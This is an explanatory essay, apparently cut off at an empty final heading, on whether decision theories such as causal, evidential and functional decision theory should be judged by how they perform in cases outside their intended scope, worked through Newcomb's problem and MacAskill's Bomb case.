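# Whether a decision theory should be judged by its performance in scenarios outside its intended scope

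## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and four ways to be out of scope

A decision theory is a rule that determines which option an agent should take, given what the agent believes and values. The agent is usually a person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) allows for any entity capable of deliberation and action. Philosophers test these rules much as they test theories in ethics. They describe a case, work out which option the rule picks, and ask whether a sensible agent would take it. Many of the cases are strange, involving beings that predict people's choices almost without error, bombs in open boxes, and prizes for reasoning in a particular way.

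The strange cases have led to a dispute about how to test decision theories. A theory's intended scope is the set of decision problems that its defenders claim it answers correctly. Some philosophers count a failure outside that scope as a reason to reject the theory, and others think such cases are the wrong test. Much of the argument concerns three theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the established rivals in academic philosophy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), as an improvement on both.

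### What a decision problem contains

In a decision problem, an agent must choose exactly one of several options. The world may be in any of several states, and the agent does not know which. An option and a state together determine an outcome. The agent gives each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

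Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are these:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

In both columns, the number in the bottom row is higher. She might conclude that she shouldn't study, since that is better whether she passes or fails. That would be a mistake, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Say her chance is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

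The student misapplied the principle of dominance, by which an agent should take an option that is better in every possible state of the world. The principle holds only where the choice does not affect the state. This condition can mean that the choice must not cause the state or, more strictly, that it must not even be evidence about the state. The two readings give the same result in the exam case. CDT follows from the causal reading and EDT from the evidential one, and the two theories differ wherever an option is evidence of something it does not cause.

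### Three kinds of "if"

Under all three theories, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. They use different probabilities to calculate this average, corresponding to different readings of "if" in the question "how likely is this state if I take this option?" In the formulas below, a is an option, s is a state, U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome they produce together, and Σ denotes the sum over all states.

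For EDT the formula is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state once the agent learns that it will take option a. The "if" is indicative, as in "If I take this option, what is the world probably like?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the contrast between the two older theories in 1978, described the resulting quantity as news value. The best option under EDT is the one that would be the best news. Computing P(s | a) requires dividing by the probability of a, so P(s | a) is undefined for an option that the agent is certain not to take.

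For CDT it is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means one sets the option to a, lets everything the option causes change to match, and leaves everything else as it was. The "if" is subjunctive, as in "What would happen if I were to take this option?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces other ways of writing the rule to Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. Lewis lists the ways the things the agent cares about might depend causally on its acts, gives each a probability, and averages over them. These versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions, but not in every conceivable case.

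Schwarz's textbook illustrates the two readings with the supposition that Nazi Germany had built nuclear weapons in 1944. On the subjunctive reading, we imagine history going differently from that point, and Hitler would probably have used the weapons. On the indicative reading, we add a surprising fact to what we already believe. We know that Germany did not use any nuclear weapons, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented it.

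FDT needs a stranger "if" than either:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(F(x) = a)) × U(a, s)

F is the agent's decision algorithm, the procedure that turns beliefs and aims into a choice, and x is everything the agent has observed. The "if" means supposing that F outputs a when given x, wherever someone runs or simulates it, and considering what the world would then be like. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, although neither causes the other's output. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink.

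FDT's formula also differs from CDT's in how it treats observations. Agents who follow CDT or EDT first update their probabilities on what they observe and then compare their options. In FDT, the observation enters only as the input to the algorithm. An FDT agent asks how well an algorithm that responds in this way to this observation would do overall, so it may act against what looks like its interest in the situation it faces.

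Applying the formula also requires a map of which facts depend on the algorithm's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for drawing one. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks this problem is fatal because, unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, there is no fact about what it would have predicted had the algorithm's output been different. The worked case below avoids this objection by assuming that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

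### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates these theories in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. Some time earlier, a predictor forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, but left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

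| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility.

An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. If it takes one box, the closed box is full with probability q. If it takes both, the closed box is full with probability 1 − q. So:

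One box: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

EDT favours taking one box when 2,000,000q is greater than 1,001,000, or when q exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The threshold is this low only because the prizes are so unequal. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the closed box may hold $2,000 instead of a million, and the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time for EDT to favour one box.

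For an agent who follows CDT, q does not affect the choice, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the agent assigns probability p to the closed box being full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. This is dominance reasoning again, but a causal decision theorist will say that it does not repeat the student's mistake, because this time the choice has no influence on the state.

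An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if its algorithm output "one box". If the predictor ran that same algorithm to make its forecast, the forecast would also have been "one box", up to the predictor's rate of error. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and the agent takes one box. The two theories can disagree when the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. Suppose the predictor checks only whether the agent once had a professor who took two boxes, a fact that happens to correlate with what people choose. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, FDT then favours taking both boxes, since no output of the agent's algorithm would change what the professor did. A follower of EDT who had forgotten the professor's choice would still take one box, provided the correlation was strong enough.

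Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice for more than fifty years. Those who favor taking one box point to the results: nearly everyone who did so left with $1 million, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000. Those who favor taking both argue that a friend who could see into the closed box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever the box contained. They add that the one-boxers' winnings don't show that one-boxing was the better choice, just as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that buying a business-class ticket makes people rich. On this view, the one-boxers were offered better options and then passed up $1,000.

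It is unclear what counts as bad performance for a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares measure performance by the utility that followers of a theory would collect on average if they faced the problem repeatedly, and by that measure CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists instead ask whether the agent chose the best of the options it actually had, which CDT's followers do. When a critic says that a theory fails in a strange scenario, it helps to ask whether they mean that its followers end up poorer or that they act irrationally.

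### Four meanings of "out of scope"

Disputes about scope typically begin when a critic describes a strange case in which followers of some decision theory do badly or act in a way that looks mad. The theory's defender accepts the description but denies that it matters, because nobody meant the theory for such a case. The defender compares the theory to a car that stalls underwater, which may still be a perfectly good car. The critic replies that a theory of rational choice should hold wherever there is a choice to make.

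The defender's reply is hard to assess because people who call a case out of scope have different complaints. Some readers dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Causal decision theorists say it is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Isaac Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while they are still deliberating, and that the problem and the theories built around it wrongly assume they can. A reply to one of these objections may not answer the others, so we need to separate at least four meanings of "out of scope".

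The complaint may be that the theory was built for another task. For example, someone might design a rule for machines that can read one another's source code, and a critic might then fault the rule for its advice to a single person facing two boxes. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 essay defending FDT, traces the theory's origin to reasoning about artificial agents of this sort. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same distinction against FDT, arguing that a decision theory is about which choices are rational, while a proposal about how to program an AI answers a different question.

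A scenario may also be out of scope because it breaks an assumption of the theory. EDT's formula divides by the probability of each option, so if the agent is already certain what it will do, the alternatives have probability zero and the formula is undefined for them. Deception can raise a similar difficulty. The discussion under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* includes a case in which an agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing, and a defender will say that each theory assumes the agent has been told the truth.

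A different complaint is that the scenario rewards or punishes agents for the theory they use. Yudkowsky and Soares invent "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays exactly those agents who follow it. Nobody would adopt the theory because of those winnings. Problems are called fair if their payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, and not on the theory it uses to decide.

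Finally, the scenario may be too improbable to matter. In Bomb, a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent sees a live bomb in one of two open boxes, and FDT recommends taking that box. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that an agent disposed to take that box would almost never find a bomb there, because the predictor who places the bomb errs only once in a trillion trillion.

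A case can be out of scope in one of these senses but within scope in the others. If a government fined everyone who believed in FDT, the scenario would target a theory as directly as the alphabet prize does, but it would be physically realistic. Bomb, by contrast, is extremely unlikely to happen to a follower of FDT, but its predictor responds only to which box the agent would take.

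## The view that a decision theory is a tool with a limited range

The comparison with a car underwater takes one line to make. Written out in full, it becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Every tool has a purpose.
2. A tool's merit is how well it serves that purpose.
3. When a tool fails at some other task, the failure shows only where its purpose ends.
4. A decision theory is a tool, and its purpose is to guide choices within a certain range of problems.
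5. Some of the scenarios that critics use lie outside that range.

It follows that failures in those scenarios take nothing away from the theory's merit.

The first three premises are hard to fault for cars. A driver can't reasonably complain that a car stalled at the bottom of a lake, but can complain if it stalls in the rain, because cars are also meant for driving in the rain. The argument therefore doesn't excuse every failure. Most of the dispute is about the last two premises. Premise 4 is false if a decision theory is a claim about what is rational, since such a claim is simply true or false. Defenders of premise 5 have to say where a decision theory's intended scope ends and why it ends there.

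Some support for premise 4 comes from fields that accept having several tools. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog essay, compares decision theories to formal models of computation such as the Turing machine and the finite automaton. Computer scientists use whichever model suits the question and don't ask which is the true one. The essay lists eight things people might mean when they call one decision theory better than another. They might mean that its choices would turn out best if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the last moment. By that standard, CDT wins in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle doesn't change the prediction. Or they might mean that actual agents who make the choices it recommends get the best results, and by that standard EDT wins. Someone writing software for an agent is asking yet another question. On this account, there is no further fact about which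 theory is best.

A commenter on the essay replies that computer scientists also rank their models. They can prove that a Turing machine computes everything a finite automaton can, and more. So even when several tools are useful, one of them may be able to do everything the others can.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought that it had a limited range. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave axioms from which much later work on expected utility starts. In it, he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent who took the first literally would make only one decision in its life, choosing among complete plans for everything that might ever happen. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people isolate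 a smaller problem and ignore the rest.

A small world, in Savage's sense, is a description of the agent's situation that ignores some distinctions between states. The grand world includes every distinction that might matter to the agent. In Savage's example of a small world, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are only two states, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. Each covers many more detailed states, which differ in whether the guests are late or the price of eggs doubles tomorrow, but these details don't affect what the cook should do with the egg. Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for selecting a small world, and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

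Deciding whether to carry an umbrella has the same structure. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (Jessica, 2025) uses this example to illustrate the Bayesian version of the theory, which assumes that the agent starts out knowing the prior probability of rain.

The economist Ken Binmore turned Savage's caution into a firm limit. In *Rational Decisions* (2009) he argued that Bayesian decision theory holds only in small worlds, where the agent can always look before it leaps, meaning that it can consider in advance every piece of information that might arrive and what it would then believe. A gambler at a roulette table can do this. Binmore's examples of large worlds, his term for Savage's grand ones, include scientific discovery and macroeconomics. A physicist in 1890 could not have given quantum mechanics a prior probability, because nobody had thought of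 it.

In *Theory-Driven Strategic Management Decisions*, Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro study managers who have no past data, such as those launching a product unlike any existing one. They find that choosing a good set of states can matter more than optimally solving the "wrong" decision problem. A manager who lists the states as "high demand" and "low demand", when the main uncertainty is whether regulators will allow the product, can calculate perfectly and still make a bad decision.

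This is a strong case for limited scope, because the limit comes from what the theory needs in order to work, and Savage described it fifteen years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Binmore's limit rules out much of ordinary economic life, but it does little for a defender who wants to exclude the strange cases. Newcomb's problem and Bomb both look like very small worlds, since each has two options, two states and exact payoffs, and no surprising information will arrive.

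Another of Savage's assumptions looks more promising as a way to mark the theory's limits. Schmidtz and Wright explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that his framework gives each state a probability that doesn't vary with the act. Newcomb's problem breaks that assumption on the evidential reading of independence, since the act is evidence about the prediction, but not on the causal reading. Whether the problem falls outside the theory's scope therefore depends on which side of the original dispute one takes.

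### Newcomb's problem as a limit on decision theory

Schmidtz and Wright draw a larger conclusion from the case. They describe it as "something like an incompleteness theorem for decision theory". The comparison is with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. They offer no such proof about decision theory. Their argument begins with the fact that there are two ways to draw the table for Newcomb's problem. One has columns for the two predictions, as in the table given earlier, and there taking both boxes is dominant. The other has columns for whether the predictor is right:

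| | Predictor right (90%) | Predictor wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option is dominant in this table. The expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so an agent who draws this table takes one box. Both tables have the payoffs right, but the agent has to choose one of them before applying any rule, and that choice determines whether the agent takes one box or both.

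They think the choice of table should follow the causal structure of the case. In an example they borrow from Nozick, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would like to be an academic, but is tempted by athletics because athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. Choosing athletics for that reason would be absurd, because Joe's career can't change who his father was.

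Often, though, people don't know the causal structure. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. If he was right, people who enjoy smoking have no reason to stop. But a smoker who isn't sure he was right does have a reason, because smoking may kill them. Schmidtz and Wright think that treating correlation as a sign of causation is a logical fallacy but often a good heuristic, like avoiding mushrooms after a meal containing them made you ill.

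They explain the disagreement over Newcomb's problem in the same way. If they were walking out of the door with the closed box under one arm, and someone ran up and offered them $1,000, they would take the money. If the box stood on a distant stage, above a trapdoor, with someone thumping around underneath, they would take only the box. In the story, the choice can't influence the contents, but with a million dollars at stake they might not believe that.

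It doesn't take much doubt. Let r be the probability that the choice does influence the contents, with the predictor's 90% reliability. If it does, taking one box is better by $799,000. If it doesn't, taking one box is worse by $1,000. One box is the better choice when:

799,000r > 1,000(1 − r)

This is true whenever r is greater than 1 in 800. An agent should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.875% sure that its choice has no influence.

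But CDT recommends this calculation, since Lewis's version averages over causal hypotheses in the same way. Schmidtz and Wright could reply that an agent without evidence about the causal structure has no justified value for r, and they are wary of probabilities that stand in for ignorance. Still, this agent only needs to judge whether r is above 1 in 800. The trapdoor case shows how much CDT depends on the agent's causal beliefs, but it gives no reason to think the theory stops applying.

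Schmidtz and Wright also agree with Nozick, who concluded in 1993 that it would be unreasonable to trust any one principle absolutely in such cases. Someone with absolute confidence in dominance would take both boxes even if the open one held a single dollar. Someone with absolute confidence in expected utility, calculated from the second table, would take only the closed box until the open one held $800,000. Few people are comfortable with both results. Schmidtz and Wright see a decision theory as something we choose to apply after checking that it suits the problem, and they think there is no all-purpose algorithm.

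The evidence does not establish the last step. People may be unsure which principle is correct because no principle is correct everywhere, or because one is and they haven't yet identified it. Mathematicians were unsure for centuries whether Fermat's last theorem was true, but their uncertainty did not limit the range of cases to which the theorem applies.

### Decision theories as idealised models

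Some philosophers have reached a similar view through the philosophy of science. Mark Colyvan, in "Idealisations in Normative Models" (2013), argues that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifications, like the assumptions that fluids are incompressible or that populations grow at a constant rate. The requirement that an agent have an exact probability for every state is an obvious candidate. Michael Titelbaum, in *Quitting Certainties* (2013), treats rules for rational belief as a modelling framework with a domain of applicability, the set of stories for which we can rely on its verdicts.

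Joe Roussos makes the case most directly in "Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling", though his subject is rational belief more than rational action. He argues that formal epistemologists are doing badly if they are proposing theories, because the theories contain many falsehoods and nobody has a method for deciding which parts to take seriously. He thinks their work succeeds if they are building models, which are a proven way to use falsehoods productively. But each model serves a particular purpose and has a limited scope. Applied to decision theory, this is close to premise 4.

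Newtonian mechanics is the natural comparison. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true value is about 2.3 times what the formula gives. Engineers are still right to use Newtonian mechanics for bridges and aeroplanes.

The comparison with Newton's laws helps the defender less than it first appears. The laws were meant to describe all motion. Physicists gave up that claim because it is false, but they kept the laws as a tool. This was justified because they could use relativity to work out where the laws go wrong and by how much, and because everyone accepted the measurements. Newcomb's problem has no comparable measurement, since someone who takes both boxes will agree that they ended up with $1,000 but deny that they chose badly.

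On the modelling view, failure in an artificially clean case should be more worrying than failure in a messy one, unless the clean case removes something that the model needs. Frictionless planes are unrealistic, but a model that ignores friction should work perfectly on one. Newcomb's problem is a similarly clean case, with exact probabilities and payoffs in cash. A commenter in *Hardened Problems Make Brittle Models*, an exchange about simplified dilemmas, asked what use it is to model complex real things if one can't model simple hypothetical ones correctly. The reply was that simple models are valuable, provided that they are robust and fit the facts. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb's problem does remove something the model needs, and that it is not a genuine decision problem at all.

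### Where a decision theory differs from a car

Decision theorists rarely restrict the scope of their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, states causal decision theory (CDT) for any set of options that makes up a decision problem. A defender can drop the claim that CDT applies universally and still use it within a limited range, as physicists did with Newtonian mechanics. But this defence concedes that CDT fails outside that range, and many causal decision theorists would reject it because they think CDT gets Newcomb's problem right.

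A driver can also stay out of the lake, but an agent who meets a predictor may be unable to avoid choosing, because declining to play is itself an option with its own payoff. Walking away from Newcomb's boxes yields nothing, which is worse than the $1,000 that taking both guarantees. In Bomb, the agent has to take one of the boxes, so if the theory doesn't apply there, the agent must choose without its guidance.

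*Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines "Floating Decision Theory", which matches CDT except that it recommends that a person falling from the Empire State Building float gently to the ground. Nobody would count such a far-fetched recommendation in its favour. One commenter answers that a decision theory is for handling whatever decisions an agent does encounter. If floating really were an option, it would be the one to take, and any sensible theory would recommend it. But the person can't float, whereas nothing obvious stops the agent in Newcomb's problem from taking either one box or two.

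A single decision theory might work both where CDT succeeds and where EDT succeeds. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that CDT and EDT each face fatal counterexamples and that FDT solves both sets. If so, there seems to be little reason to keep a theory that handles only one set. Relativity similarly improves on Newtonian mechanics, giving nearly the same answers at low speeds and better ones at high speeds.

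FDT's critics argue that it performs poorly even in ordinary cases. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that there is usually no fact about what other algorithms would do had the agent's own output been different, FDT gives no definite answer in those cases and so is no improvement on its rivals there. Its opponents also deny that it succeeds in Newcomb's problem, since they regard taking one box as a mistake.

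Some writers sympathetic to FDT avoid comparing it with rival theories by giving it a different purpose. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents it as a theory of what to commit to, which is not what CDT and EDT are for. (LessWrong is an online forum where FDT has many supporters.) In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, a commenter suggests that people's existing decision theories aren't wrong but can't correctly formalise problems with high-performance predictors, which FDT shows how to do. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory shades into game theory, the study of choices by agents who respond to one another, whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions.

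These proposals at least supply the boundary that premise 5 needs, but it is not sharp. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT recommend different choices even when the predictor does only slightly better than a coin toss, as a perceptive friend could. Excluding every predictor good enough to make the theories disagree would exclude much of ordinary social life, but excluding only near-perfect predictors would leave the same disagreement in cases that are still within scope.

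### A boundary drawn after the failure

The more basic worry is that a defender can always dismiss a counterexample as out of scope. The student who reasoned by dominance that she shouldn't study was following the rule "always take the option that is better in every state". A defender of that rule could say that exams are outside its scope, and then say the same about flu vaccinations when it goes wrong there. The rule would never be refuted, but it would be useless, because nobody could tell whether to trust it until they knew the right answer by other means.

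Yet everyone accepts that dominance applies only when the choice does not affect the state. This restriction is respectable because it explains why the student went wrong and identifies the vaccination case before anyone makes the same mistake there. "Dominance works except in exams" does neither. Whether a restriction was introduced before or after the first counterexample matters less than whether it helps us anticipate the next one.

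The history of decision theory gives some reason to be suspicious of this view. *Splitting Decision Theories* describes a repeating cycle in work on how AI systems should decide. Someone proposes a theory, someone else invents a case in which its followers lose all their money, perhaps to a blackmailer, and then a new theory appears to handle that case. The essay adds that any two distinct theories decide differently in some thought experiments. So if every theory may exclude the cases where it does worse than a rival, no theory can ever count as performing worse than another.

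Restrictions on scope can also be used against a rival theory. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt responds to critics who called CDT superfluous because it did no better than EDT "in the problems that matter". He argues that CDT is better. Anyone free to choose which problems matter could easily win the critics' comparison. For example, a causal decision theorist would include Newcomb's problem, while a critic who thinks the case is a curiosity would leave it out.

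### Switching between theories

If each theory has its own range, the obvious policy is to use several. The agent identifies the kind of problem it faces, then applies the theory suited to it. It might use CDT for most problems and FDT for those that involve a predictor.

Schmidtz and Wright offer a rule of this sort. The agent should first look for a way to divide the states so that their probabilities don't depend causally on what it does. If one option is dominant on such a division, the agent should take it. Otherwise, it should calculate expected utilities from conditional probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright note that the second step assumes those probabilities reflect causal influence, which the agent may be unable to check.

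This rule favors CDT. If the agent knows that its choice can't affect the boxes, it should take both under the first step, as it should under CDT. A follower of EDT would object that the sorting should depend on whether the act is evidence about the state, and by that test the first step would never apply to Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT and EDT would therefore still disagree, now about how to sort problems.

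Letting the agent choose its tool case by case doesn't help. Suppose an agent stands in front of the boxes with both CDT and EDT available. It will choose whichever theory it uses to make the choice. If it uses CDT, it will reason that the closed box is already full or empty, so switching to EDT would cost it $1,000. If it uses EDT, it will reason that agents who apply EDT tend to find a million dollars. Telling the agent to use whichever theory performs best in the case at hand raises the earlier disagreement about what counts as performing well.

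If someone did find a satisfactory switching rule, the rule and its component theories would together return an option for any decision problem, which is all a decision theory does. Each component would have a limited range, but the combination would be a general theory, and critics could test it on Newcomb's problem and Bomb like any other. To say that the combination also has a limited range, a defender would need another rule for switching between combinations.

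The alternative is to rely on judgement instead of a rule. Schmidtz and Wright call the division of states an art that comes before decision theory, and Savage left the selection of small worlds to judgement and experience. This position is coherent and probably describes how people use decision theory in practice. But experienced decision theorists have disagreed about how to classify Newcomb's problem since 1969. If judgement alone determines when to switch, neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

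## The view that one wrong answer in any coherent case refutes a theory

Someone who regards a decision theory as a tool can accept that it sometimes fails. That is harder for someone who regards it as a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational, whether or not anyone could use it to decide. A criterion of rightness makes a universal claim:

For every decision problem, the rational option is the one that the theory recommends.

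If a decision theory claims to give the right answer to every problem, one wrong answer makes that claim false, however rare the problem. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and someone who stopped there might conclude that it always does. For n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The general claim is therefore false, even though it holds for the first forty values and few people will ever need the value for 40.

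Philosophers test decision theories in the same way, but they can't check the answers by multiplying. A critic has to show that the case is coherent, that the theory recommends a particular option, and that the option is wrong. To show that it is wrong, the critic usually relies on a judgement readers will share. A bad outcome doesn't show that the option was wrong. If you bet on a fair coin at two to one in your favour and lose, the theory that recommended the bet still gave the right answer.

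### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to refute FDT with a single case, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box it would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

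The last details rule out some explanations for taking Left. The agent can't be protecting its reputation, because nobody else remains to judge it. It also can't be keeping up a habit that will help it with later predictors.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option will yield should choose the option with the highest utility. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything they see by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well. An agent that is 99.9% sure the bomb is real should still pay the $100.

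Let V be the value of the agent's life in dollars. A CDT agent reasons that the bomb is already in Left and that its choice can't remove the bomb. Left costs V and Right costs $100, so the agent takes Right.

An agent who follows EDT also takes Right, although it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see inside the closed box, so its choice is evidence about the contents. In Bomb, the agent has already seen the bomb in Left. It assigns probability 1 to the bomb being there, even on the supposition that it will take Left, so its choice provides no further evidence.

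FDT treats the sight of the bomb and the note as an input to the agent's algorithm. The predictor's simulation ran the same algorithm, so if the algorithm returned "Left" for that input, the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and she would have left the box empty. The agent would then keep its $100. If the algorithm returned "Right", the simulation would have done the same, and the agent would pay the $100. "Left" therefore has the better result, apart from the predictor's very rare errors. So an agent who follows FDT takes Left, even though it can see the bomb there, and burns to death.

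MacAskill considers this much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

### The defence that the policy is what counts

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, the pseudonymous blogger Heighn accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that Left is correct. Heighn's view is that we should judge the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might observe, by how people who follow that policy generally fare.

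An agent whose policy is to take Left meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, while one whose policy is to take Right pays every time. The expected costs are:

Left policy: 10⁻²⁴ × V

Right policy: $100

The Left policy has the lower expected cost if V, the value the agent places on its life, is less than $100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times annual world output. If the agent values its life at $1 million, a figure suggested in the comments on Heighn's essay, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁸. People accept a far greater risk of death to save far less than $100 when they drive across town for a cheaper television.

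If an agent put no finite price on its life, the inequality would never hold, and FDT would recommend Right. But the agent would also have to refuse the drive across town and every other avoidable risk of death, whatever it stood to gain.

Heighn quotes a commenter called Vaniver, who compares a critic who points to the one FDT agent that the bomb kills to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding. The passengers made a reasonable decision and were unlucky.

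A commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that much of the example's force comes from its horror. The commenter thinks most people would refuse $100 to press a button that has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's recommendation less shocking, but the agent would still be choosing to lose $1,000 when it could see that the alternative was to lose $100. If Guaranteed Payoffs is correct, that choice is also a mistake.

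### What the case leaves unspecified

The calculation above compares only two policies. An agent might prefer a third, which is to take Left unless there is a bomb in it. Whether this works depends on something MacAskill doesn't specify, namely what the simulated agent saw. The expected costs are:

| Policy | The simulated agent sees a bomb in Left | The simulated agent sees Left empty |
|---|---|---|
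| Always take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × V | 10⁻²⁴ × V |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left unless it contains a bomb | about $100 | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 |

Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty box. Under the third policy it takes Left, so the predictor puts no bomb there, and the real agent takes Left for free. If the predictor errs, the real agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to take Right. The third policy is therefore better than always taking Left for anyone who values their life at more than $100. As a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out, if the case is read this way, a theory of FDT's kind recommends Right when the agent sees a bomb, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

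FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent sees a bomb. In that case, the third policy leads the simulated agent to take Right, so the predictor plants a bomb and the real agent has to pay. The note complicates this setup because it reports a prediction that the predictor can't make until she has run the simulation, so she would have to show the simulated agent a note that might turn out to be false. The simplest fix is to stipulate that she predicts what the agent would do if it saw a bomb and such a note, and plants the bomb only if she predicts Right.

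The case also gives only the predictor's overall error rate, while the calculation needs the probability that she wrongly predicts Right for someone who would take Left. If only one person in a billion would take Left, and all her errors concerned those people, her error rate for them would be 10⁻¹⁵, and the Left policy would be better only if a life were worth less than $10¹⁷. That is still an enormous sum, so the difference between the two error rates matters little here. It would matter more with a less accurate predictor.

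If the simulation is so detailed that the simulated agent is conscious, an agent who sees the bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. One commenter on MacAskill's essay concludes that it should take Left, because it is almost certainly in the simulation. Another notes that a selfish agent would reason differently. If it is in the simulation, its choice makes no difference to it, since the simulation will end anyway. If it is real, Left will kill it, so it should take Right. This second commenter is discussing updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT in which the agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thinks this is a real difficulty if the theory is meant for humans,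 who seem to be selfish in this way, but less of one for someone designing an AI, who needn't give it such values.

These gaps make Bomb as originally worded a poor counterexample. But the repaired version is coherent, and FDT still recommends Left in it for any agent that values its life at an ordinary finite sum, so the dispute becomes whether Left is wrong.

### Before the evidence or after it

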